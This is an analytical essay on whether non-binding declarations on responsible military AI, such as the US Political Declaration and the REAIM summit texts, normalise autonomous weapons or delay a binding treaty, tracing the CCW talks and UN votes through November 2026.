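# Do "responsible use" declarations legitimize military AI and autonomous weapons?

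## The declarations and the treaty that campaigners want

Since 2023, groups of governments have endorsed several texts on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. The main ones are the US Political Declaration, which the State Department launched in The Hague in February 2023, and the outcome documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. None of these texts is legally binding. A government that endorses one is stating a policy, which it can later change without breaking a treaty.

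The effort to write a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would bind the states that join it, is older than the declarations and continues alongside them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants that treaty, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots says that declarations of responsible use obstruct the treaty and make the weapons look acceptable. Defenders reply that the declarations set useful norms now, cover much more than weapons, and reach governments that would never sign a treaty.

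### Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The definition in Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* stresses that, for some time after activation, sensor processing determines exactly what the weapon hits, where and when. A soldier who sends such a weapon against armoured vehicles may know which valley it will search but not which vehicle it will strike.

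Diplomats use a more technical wording in their Geneva discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and a protocol banning blinding lasers. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) keeps a running draft of what an agreement might contain. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS, as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the target parameters beforehand or if its user aims it only at objects. The list of verbs is in dispute, and the experts spent two years on whether "identify" belongs in it, according to *Target Selection by Machines*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Because a weapon must perform every listed task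 to meet the definition, adding a task can only reduce the range of weapons covered.

Military AI is a far wider category than autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* includes autonomous weapons in it, along with cyber operations, logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems, which process data to help people decide. Software that recommends targets is a decision-support system. It is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person selects the target, even if that person approves each recommendation in seconds. The ICRC still lists decision support among the applications that worry it most, partly because people rely on it too much.

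Until recently, governments discussed military AI mostly in terms of autonomous weapons. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the discussion broadened in 2023, the year of the first declarations. Defenders of the declarations can see the wider scope as an advantage, while critics can argue that it draws attention away from autonomous weapons.

### The US Political Declaration

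The current text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, dates from November 2023 and is two pages long. It lists ten measures (A to J) that states "should" take and things that endorsing states "will" do, starting with putting the measures into practice. Steene and Jenks (2023) give a useful commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the text, but Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not.

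Under Measure A, armed forces should adopt and implement the principles. Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that they use military AI consistently with their legal obligations, and should consider how AI could help protect civilians. A legal review examines whether a force could use a weapon lawfully. Steene and Jenks treat it as one example among several; training troops in the law of armed conflict or setting up a system for reporting violations would also be an appropriate step.

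Under measure C, senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Steene and Jenks note that the measure does not cover use, which they place under other measures. As an example of such oversight, they cite a Pentagon directive that requires senior review of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding.

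Measures D and E call for states to minimize unintended bias and for the relevant personnel to exercise "appropriate care". Measure F, on documentation, calls for developers to use methods, data sources and design procedures that defence personnel can understand and audit. Steene and Jenks make clear that it gives no one outside a state's own defence establishment access to this information.

Measure G covers training for people who use these systems or approve their use. They should understand the systems' limits well enough to judge when to rely on them and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. Under Measure H, systems should have explicit, well-defined uses. Measure I adds rigorous testing within those uses and throughout a system's life, and monitoring of self-learning systems in case critical safety features degrade. Measure J covers safeguards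 against failure, such as a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Six of the ten measures contain some form of the word "appropriate", which leaves a great deal to each endorser's judgment. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, at least for testing and safeguards. They argue that "military AI capabilities" range from weapons to payroll software, and that the rigour should rise with the consequences of failure.

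Endorsers also pledge to announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" on how they carry it out, continue discussions among themselves, and promote the measures elsewhere "without prejudice" to discussions in other forums. The text does not provide for inspections or name any weapon that endorsers will give up.

The February 2023 version was different. It had twelve points, which the trade magazine report Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The main changes were these:

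| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No clause |
| Human judgment | Care includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care", with no mention of levels of judgment |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them |
| Law | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI only in line with the law | "Appropriate steps"; the word "only" is gone |
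| Deactivation | States design systems so that they can disengage or deactivate them | One example of a suitable safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how the practices apply to exports of military AI | No mention |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce the risk |
| Civilians | No mention in the measures | States consider using AI to protect them better |

Most, but not all, of the edits loosened the text. The opening paragraph of the February version applied humanitarian law to the use of AI in armed conflict (U.S. Department of State, 2023). In November the drafters added that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, in wartime or not.

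The most notable deletion is the nuclear clause, which came closer to an absolute rule than anything else in the declaration. At the launch, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had treated it as a central proposal. The United States had already accepted the commitment elsewhere. SIPRI (2025) traces it to a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022 under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Steene and Jenks do not mention the deletion. A state that endorses the November text makes no promise about nuclear weapons by doing so.

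The revised version did attract signatures. The State Department had announced no endorsers as of October 2023, but on 1 November Vice President Harris announced 32. The figure was 47 by the middle of the month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, published by the Pentagon's news service. It was 51 in January 2024, including the United States, according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, puts it at 54 that March, when endorsers met and planned three working groups. New endorsements slowed after mid-November, though the total may have changed since March 2024. The countries added in November included Japan, Singapore, Libya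 and the Dominican Republic, and *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls these additions the most important part of the update.

### The three REAIM documents

REAIM addresses companies, universities and campaign groups as well as states, so its texts are looser. The Call to Action from The Hague (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points. Sixteen mostly recognise, note or stress claims, such as that AI may reduce harm to civilians, that nobody can fully foresee its effects, and that humans must remain accountable. One of these points weighs the danger of adopting AI too early against the military disadvantage of adopting it too late. The other nine invite research, dialogue and national strategies. The document does not contain the words "weapon" or "autonomous". The summit also led to a Global Commission, which the Government of the Netherlands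 (2023) said would clarify how to define military AI and set conditions for governing it.

REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Blueprint for Action from the September summit in Seoul, is more specific. Its 20 paragraphs list AI-enabled weapons among the uses that deserve particular attention, and mention measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". The Blueprint restores the nuclear clause almost word for word. It also says that work on responsible AI does "not hamper" research and innovation. It acknowledges both the US Declaration and the CCW talks and describes such initiatives as complementary, which is also the defenders' position.

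REAIM issued the Pathways to Action in A Coruña in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that the United States and China declined to endorse it. REAIM meant the document to turn principles into practice, and its 21 numbered recommendations read more like an administrator's checklist. It recommends that states conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and train operators before they use a system in the field. It also suggests that they might appoint a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and it recommends that decision-support systems support human judgement and not replace it. The Pathways again omits the nuclear clause and, like its two predecessors, prohibits no weapon.

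### The two-tier treaty

Campaigners want a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says explicitly that the aim is to stop only the most unacceptable systems.

Stop Killer Robots would prohibit systems that do not allow meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, limit and answer for each use of force. Its examples are a weapon whose user cannot limit where or how long it operates, and a weapon that can change its type of target mid-mission without human approval. The ICRC (2026) would ban much the same group of systems, but its criterion is predictability. It would prohibit systems whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

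Both organisations would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign would ban them even where a human keeps control, because it believes a machine that processes people as sensor data treats them as objects. The ICRC relies more on law and practice. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces and armed groups could also acquire the weapons.

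All other autonomous weapons would be lawful within limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The ICRC would allow them to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Without this limit, in the ICRC's example, a weapon could strike a civilian bus that had carried troops but had since returned to ordinary service.

This second tier overlaps heavily with the declarations. The CCW draft of December 2025 contains legal reviews, testing, training, steps against bias and a means of deactivation, and endorsers of the US text have already accepted nearly all of these as good practice. The treaty campaigners want differs from the declarations mainly in its prohibitions and legal force. Even the CCW draft includes only some of those prohibitions. It rules out weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as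 the law requires, but it does not ban targeting people, and by August 2026 it no longer contained an earlier limit to military objects. The ICRC wanted both the ban and the limit in the text so that it would do more than restate existing law, but still judged the draft good enough to start negotiations.

### How the CCW and the General Assembly decide

The CCW works by consensus, so one objecting party can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the expert group's mandate for 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or another voluntary text. The experts also treat nothing as agreed until everything is, which lets any delegation reopen a settled paragraph. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American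 Journal of International Law*, found that the consensus requirement had held the group to modest results for years and that a clear majority of states favoured a binding instrument. The United States was among those opposed.

Article 8 of the CCW still offers a way to at least start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference follows. States outside the CCW could attend.

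The UN Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote and no veto. Most resolutions pass by a simple majority of those voting, but important questions need two-thirds. Resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. They do not bind states, but they can open treaty negotiations, and the Assembly was where states drafted the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) called an Assembly mandate the best opportunity for a treaty. By August 2026, ahead of that November's CCW Review Conference, the campaign cared more about starting negotiations than about which forum held them.

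States could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by consensus or by majority vote, and neither route can oblige an unwilling state to join. Consensus gives the major military powers a reason to keep negotiating and lets them block what they dislike. A majority can go ahead without them, but the treaty might then bind mostly states with few such weapons.

### Three claims to test

When the US Declaration appeared, an official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. That complaint and the wider criticism of the REAIM texts conflate three claims that can be true or false independently.

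One claim is that the texts normalize autonomous weapons, because a promise to use them responsibly assumes that states will use them and makes a contested practice look ordinary. The American journal's note lends this some support, since it describes the "responsible AI" approach as an attempt to facilitate military AI rather than prohibit it. Another claim is that the texts delay a treaty by giving governments something easier to sign and a reason to say that work is already under way. Testing this claim requires asking what would have happened in Geneva and New York without the texts. A third claim is that the texts restrain nobody, so endorsers build and use what they would have anyway. Critics who make this last claim still have to explain how texts that don't affect conduct could shift opinion or slow a negotiation.

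## Whether a promise of responsible use makes autonomous weapons acceptable

The argument that declarations normalize autonomous weapons has three steps. First, a text that sets conditions for using a weapon without prohibiting anything seems to permit the weapon. Second, the word "responsible" shifts attention from whether armed forces should have the weapon to how they should use it. Third, when dozens of governments endorse the text, they give the weapon's use a legitimacy that one army could not. Defenders of the declarations have an answer to each step, though some answers are stronger than others.

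### What the US text leaves out

Within a week of the launch, Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) objected that the US text did not prohibit systems that target people or systems that people cannot meaningfully control. It also did not identify limits on how long, how widely or on what scale a weapon may operate. Without these prohibitions and limits, the campaign argued, the declaration "permits the development and use" of autonomous weapons.

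The campaign also accused the United States of retreating from its own position. In March 2022, the United States had joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in submitting a written proposal to the CCW's expert group (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3*). The August version, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), has a section on prohibited weapons that would bar anyone from designing an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no human command would be responsible. Developers would also have to ensure that users can anticipate and control the weapon's effects as the law requires. The proposal also suggests limits on target types, duration, area and scale, which is much of what the campaign found missing from the declaration.

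The campaign compared the two texts correctly, but the earlier text was weaker than the campaign's statement implied. Each of its prohibitions describes a weapon that humanitarian law already rules out, and none protects soldiers from being targeted. Its limits on time and area are measures that states "can" take. Stop Killer Robots itself described the six governments' principles as non-binding in its account of the UN talks.

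The United States did not abandon the proposal either. On 13 March 2023, less than a month after the launch in The Hague, the same six governments submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), with almost the same list of forbidden designs. Under its last article, the draft neither creates a legal obligation nor authorizes a departure from one. The United States kept its prohibitions in the forum that deals with autonomous weapons and left them out of the declaration, which covers military AI as a whole. The omission is real, but it is hard to call it a change of policy. The draft also endorses autonomous weapons more directly than anything in the declaration does, advising commanders that they "may need to consider" one where using it could be a feasible precaution to protect civilians.

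The legal reply to the campaign is that a political declaration cannot permit anything. As Steene and Jenks point out, endorsement leaves a state's existing obligations unchanged. A government that fielded an indiscriminate weapon could not cite its signature as a defence. The reply is correct about legal permission, but it is weaker where governments disagree about what the law forbids. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wrote that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons but does not "hold all the answers". Where the law is unsettled, a declaration with no prohibitions leaves the decision to each endorser.

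### An invented munition

To see why the omission matters, suppose a commander launches a small flying munition over three kilometres of front line for forty minutes. Its thermal camera and software search for the profile of an upright human figure on foot, carrying something long. When they find a match, the munition dives and explodes without anyone approving the strike.

An army that had endorsed the US Declaration could carry out its measures conscientiously and still field this weapon. Its lawyers would review the weapon, and a senior official would approve its development and deployment. Engineers would test it, look for unintended bias and document the design for the army's own auditors. The army would define a use for it, such as attacking infantry in areas that civilians have left, then train the operators and fit a means of deactivation. The legal review is the step most likely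 to stop the project, and its result would depend on how that army reads the law.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the reviewer strong reasons to refuse. Whoever activates the weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any point in the forty minutes. But a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one preparing to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. An army that sent out swarms of munitions that could not recognise surrender or injury might also break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

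The ICRC nonetheless describes a significant risk of violations in realistic combat, though it does not say that every use would be illegal. A reviewer who followed the six governments' draft articles would ask whether the commander meant to strike military objectives and whether the weapon was reliable enough in those circumstances. That reviewer might well approve the use of a munition with good test results in a sector emptied of civilians.

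The two-tier treaty that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want would prohibit the munition, whatever its test results, because it targets people. If the engineers changed its target profile to battle tanks, the treaty would allow it within limits. The ICRC would confine it to places without civilians and require effective human supervision.

Other two-tier designs would give a different answer. A working paper submitted to the CCW GGE (2022) would ban weapons operating "completely outside human control" and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. A commander chose the place and time for the invented munition, so it would probably be regulated rather than banned.

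| Text | Munition set to target people | Same munition set to target tanks |
|---|---|---|
| US Political Declaration | Possible if the army's own review clears it | Possible if the army's own review clears it |
| Six governments' draft articles | Possible if users can anticipate and control its effects | Possible on the same condition |
| Narrower two-tier paper | Probably regulated | Regulated |
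| Treaty that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want | Prohibited | Allowed within limits |

The omission therefore has practical consequences, at least for weapons that target people. But the example also creates a difficulty for the campaign, because its own treaty would regulate many autonomous weapons and so openly accept them, with the force of law. If setting conditions for a weapon is enough to make it respectable, the treaty would do this more effectively than any declaration. Campaigners can reasonably answer that their treaty would first ban the worst weapons, but this implies that the problem is the missing prohibition, not the promise of responsible use itself.

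### The word "responsible"

*"Responsible AI" in the Military Domain* (2023), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, grew out of a panel at the first REAIM summit. It argued that advocates of responsible AI assume military AI is here to stay, which leaves only how to use it open for discussion. Each government can then define "responsible" for itself, and at the time only a few had publicly explained what they meant by it. The post cited two researchers, Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who described the concept as so far "more or less an empty shell".

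The vagueness also allowed many officials at the summit to suggest that some countries' military AI would be responsible and other countries' would automatically be irresponsible. As a result, common rules began to look like a contest with winners and losers. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argued there that responsibility should include deciding when not to use AI, especially in decisions about life and death.

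US officials deliberately shifted the question about military AI in general from whether to use it to how. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, told the summit that the United States approached military AI with "responsible speed", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. She meant that the pursuit of AI's benefits had to be safe and lawful. A US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks reproduce lists preserving states' "ability to responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain" among the declaration's goals. It is less clear that this shift extended to autonomous weapons, because the same government was discussing in Geneva which of those to rule out.

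Critics think the label "military AI" helps make autonomous weapons seem acceptable. It puts a weapon that kills without approval in the same category as accounting software, which may make the weapon seem less harmful. Steene and Jenks deny that "military AI capabilities" is a euphemism for weapons, but their examples give the critics some support. They illustrate the measure on unintended bias with software that screens personnel for promotion, and safeguards with self-destruct systems on space-launch vehicles. Someone could read both passages without thinking of a sensor that mistakes a farmer for a soldier.

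The defenders' best reply, however, is that the declaration's breadth lets it cover software that recommends targets. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover such software, because a person still approves each target. Yet that approval may mean little. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, says in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) that people supervising automated targeting sometimes have as little as ten seconds to decide. The declaration's measure on training against automation bias applies to these supervisors. The measure is modest, but the campaigners' treaty contains nothing for them unless states widen its scope.

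A wide scope can still include prohibitions, though. *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025), a submission by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), opposes every military use of AI. Acheson argues that AI lowers the threshold for using force, amplifies racial and gender bias, and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for deaths. Acheson also argues that companies that profit from the technology will outpace attempts to govern it, so prohibition is "the only responsible path".

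WILPF would not approve any military AI under any conditions, so it avoids the difficulty that Stop Killer Robots has with its second tier. But the resulting ban is very broad. It would cover an army's AI payroll system, to which Acheson's environmental objections may apply but the arguments about killing do not.

### What endorsement adds

The US government presented endorsement as a way to create norms. Vergun described the declaration as part of an effort to build "strong norms", and VOA's *The Future of Military AI Use*, a US government editorial, gave the declaration's purpose as an "international consensus" on responsible use. But if 47 signatures can help make careful testing normal, they can presumably help make the tested weapons normal too. Defenders of the declaration would need to show that endorsement has the good effect and not the bad one.

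But a government can endorse a rule about testing without committing to approve whatever passes the test. In February 2023, according to the Opinio Juris post, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states agreed on the urgent need to negotiate a binding instrument with prohibitions. The Dominican Republic endorsed the declaration that November, so at least one government in the region evidently saw it as compatible with such an instrument.

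Defenders also say that shared norms are a first step, and Steene and Jenks call the declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". Even the Opinio Juris post allowed that such texts could be good first steps if they broadened a debate fixed on futuristic weapons. Endorsers undertake to refine the measures and add others they find appropriate, but they do not undertake to work towards a prohibition. The *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), made by the United States and 69 other states that October, had listed "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints" as possible responses to the risks. The declaration supplied principles and good practices but few limitations.

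The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, took a middle view in its press release on the day of the launch, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). Michael Klare, a senior fellow, found the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but warned that a state could endorse them and then violate them "with impunity". The association also wanted treaty negotiations. It objected that the declaration was too weak to protect anyone, whereas the campaign feared that it would make the weapons respectable.

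### How weapons become normal in practice

Research by Bode and colleagues comes closest to evidence on normalization. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) distinguishes norms that states argue over in public from norms that grow out of designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them. Much of that practice is secret, so, according to Ruigrok, the team reads manufacturers' brochures and interviews, compares military systems with similar civilian ones, observes UN meetings and talks informally with officials.

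Air defence provides the longest record. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) drew on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and an analysis of well-known failures. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) lists those failures as the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003. Since the 1960s, designers had given machines more of the work of detecting and tracking targets, because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. Operators became supervisors who had little to do for long periods and then only seconds to authorize an attack. They also had trouble understanding what the system was doing. A human was still in charge, and armed forces came to accept this reduced role as sufficient.

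Bode (2025) finds similar problems in decision-support software and in loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. STM advertised its Kargu-2 munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the weapon to attack autonomously in 2020. STM disputed this, saying that an operator performs the weapon's missions.

These habits began decades before the diplomacy, according to the project's own summary, CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*. Once public debate began, governments ignored the older systems, set them apart because they had human operators, or praised them as "best practices". Bode argued in a lecture, announced in the Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms?*, that the debate had "discursively validated" the norm without scrutinising its content.

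This research does not show that declarations cause normalization. The reduced human role that Bode describes was routine long before 2023, so the declarations cannot have created it. The studies also do not compare endorsers with other states, or track what officials considered acceptable before and after endorsement. The research does support the weaker claim that a public text can lend approval to an existing practice by failing to examine it. The US Declaration is open to that criticism because it sets no minimum for the time or information an operator needs before approving a strike.

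Bode (2025) also gives the other side some support by counting the declaration among the texts that have made human control a soft legal norm, meaning a voluntary commitment that states recognise. The evidence for including it is thin, because the passage Bode cites is about senior officials overseeing development and deployment, which is very different from controlling a particular strike.

For weapons like the invented munition, a declaration could still influence opinion before attacks on people become routine, because the ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. The main exception is the landmine, which the ICRC classes as a simple autonomous weapon. Armies used mines far less restrictively, and civilians suffered terribly. States first restricted anti-personnel mines, then adopted a treaty banning them in 1997.

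## Whether non-binding texts have held off a treaty at the United Nations

Campaigners also say that the declarations delay the treaty. A government that opposes a treaty could point to a declaration as proof that it is already acting. Diplomats who are drafting and promoting a declaration could have less time to work on a treaty. An undecided government could endorse a declaration, tell its public that it has acted, and put off a choice that might annoy an ally.

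Undecided governments matter most to this argument. A determined opponent would resist a treaty with or without a declaration as an excuse. But if a declaration satisfies governments that would otherwise have pressed for a treaty, the treaty loses their support.

### Complement, alternative or antagonist

Lawyers often call treaties hard law and voluntary commitments soft law. In *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack observed that most scholars saw soft law as either an alternative or a complement to a treaty. States choose the alternative because it is quicker and easier, while a complement prepares the way for a treaty or fills in its details. Shaffer and Pollack added that soft law can be an antagonist, when states that dislike a hard rule promote a soft one to weaken it. They thought this most likely where powerful states disagree about who would gain and lose.

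States should behave differently in each case. If the declarations complement a treaty, states that endorse them should keep calling for one; if they are an alternative, those states should lose interest in a treaty. If they are antagonists, the treaty's opponents should be proposing voluntary texts in the same meetings where other states propose binding ones.

### The proposal of 2017

Before the US text, France and Germany proposed a political declaration on autonomous weapons at the first meeting of the CCW's expert group in November 2017. In it, states would have affirmed that humans should make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons they use. A code of conduct might have followed.

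Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from the meeting that most states already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. The campaign wanted a ban and did not accept a declaration as a substitute.

The CCW never adopted the Franco-German declaration. In 2018 the experts agreed on a list of guiding principles instead. Human Rights Watch (2019), which then coordinated the campaign, complained that the list did not suggest a treaty as a possible goal, although most states taking part had called for one. The principles became useful to governments that wanted the expert talks to continue. In a later submission to the UN, the United States listed them, by then eleven, as part of the group's "significant body of work".

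The deadlock was at least five years old when the State Department launched its own declaration in February 2023. The US position was not new either. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that the United States "continues to believe that it is not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, citing basic disagreements among the experts.

Stop Killer Robots noted that the launch came a week before a conference in Costa Rica where Latin American and Caribbean states were expected to call for treaty negotiations. Whatever the reason for the timing, 33 states still called for negotiations.

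### The votes in New York

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. One of the figures below comes from the First Committee. Attendance differs between the committee and the full Assembly, so committee totals are a poor guide to trends in Assembly votes. In 2023, for example, 164 states voted in favour in the committee and 152 in the Assembly.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
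|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The requests became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution called on CCW parties to complete their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 draft asked them to move on to negotiations, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report based largely on UN documents. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the draft, and China abstained.

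These votes are evidence against a large loss of interest in a treaty. But a government gives up very little by voting for a resolution. None of the resolutions opened negotiations in the Assembly, though a majority there could have done so, and the last two referred the work back to Geneva.

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two responsible-AI summits, took the subject to the UN in New York with a separate resolution on AI in the military domain. It asked for governments' views on uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, leaving those to the existing resolution. The Netherlands also chaired the CCW's expert group from 2024 and led the drafting of its elements, so at least one sponsor of the voluntary texts was doing much of the work on which a treaty would build.

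The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023. In 2025 it voted against both that resolution and the one on military AI, as did Russia. The 2025 votes are only weak evidence against the claim that the previous administration used its declaration on responsible AI to distract others from a treaty, because a new president had since taken office.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

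On the last day of the CCW's expert talks in September 2026, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats doubted there would be any agreement. The experts nonetheless adopted their report by consensus, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The CCW's parties therefore had a text to work from when they met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly review.

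The September text keeps all three verbs of the earlier definition: identify, select and engage. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and timing. According to 日本時事新聞, the text recommends a responsible human chain of command; suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale; a means of deactivation where feasible; and steps against bias and automation bias.

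Like the earlier drafts, this text overlaps heavily with the US Declaration, apart from the operational limits. The ICRC pointed out in a working paper that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

The part of the text that everyone agreed on resembles a declaration, but this is weak evidence that soft law diluted hard law. A text that needs the consent of the United States and Russia would probably have come out this way even without REAIM.

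Before the conference, governments proposed very different next steps. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations rather than repeat the same discussion.

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument (quoted at length in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that states could adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and would avoid separate legal regimes that apply only to the countries that ratify one. It also argued that nobody had established that autonomous weapons need new prohibitions, and that autonomy, used appropriately, could reduce the risk to civilians.

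| | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven-state proposal | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
| Mandate that the conference adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

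Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the rights of observers, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Their substantive positions were also far apart. The United States, Russia and Israel held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, though one diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that even a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts was possible.

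The parties reached agreement in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature, and report in 2028. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the experts only had to formulate elements of an instrument, but the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The group must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the group makes recommendations by consensus, any party that opposes a treaty can stop it from recommending one.

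The treaty's supporters got the 2028 date from one of their proposals, and the United States got the ten days a year it had sought. Neither side has yet secured what it wanted on legal form.

Reactions depended on which part of the outcome people focused on. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, saw a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

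The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it was somewhat encouraged by how many states had supported one. Stop Killer Robots complained that states had adopted a watered-down mandate that did not really open the way to a treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs a campaign group on AI risks, blamed the consensus rule in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged states to "take the issue elsewhere".

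### Did the declarations cause the delay?

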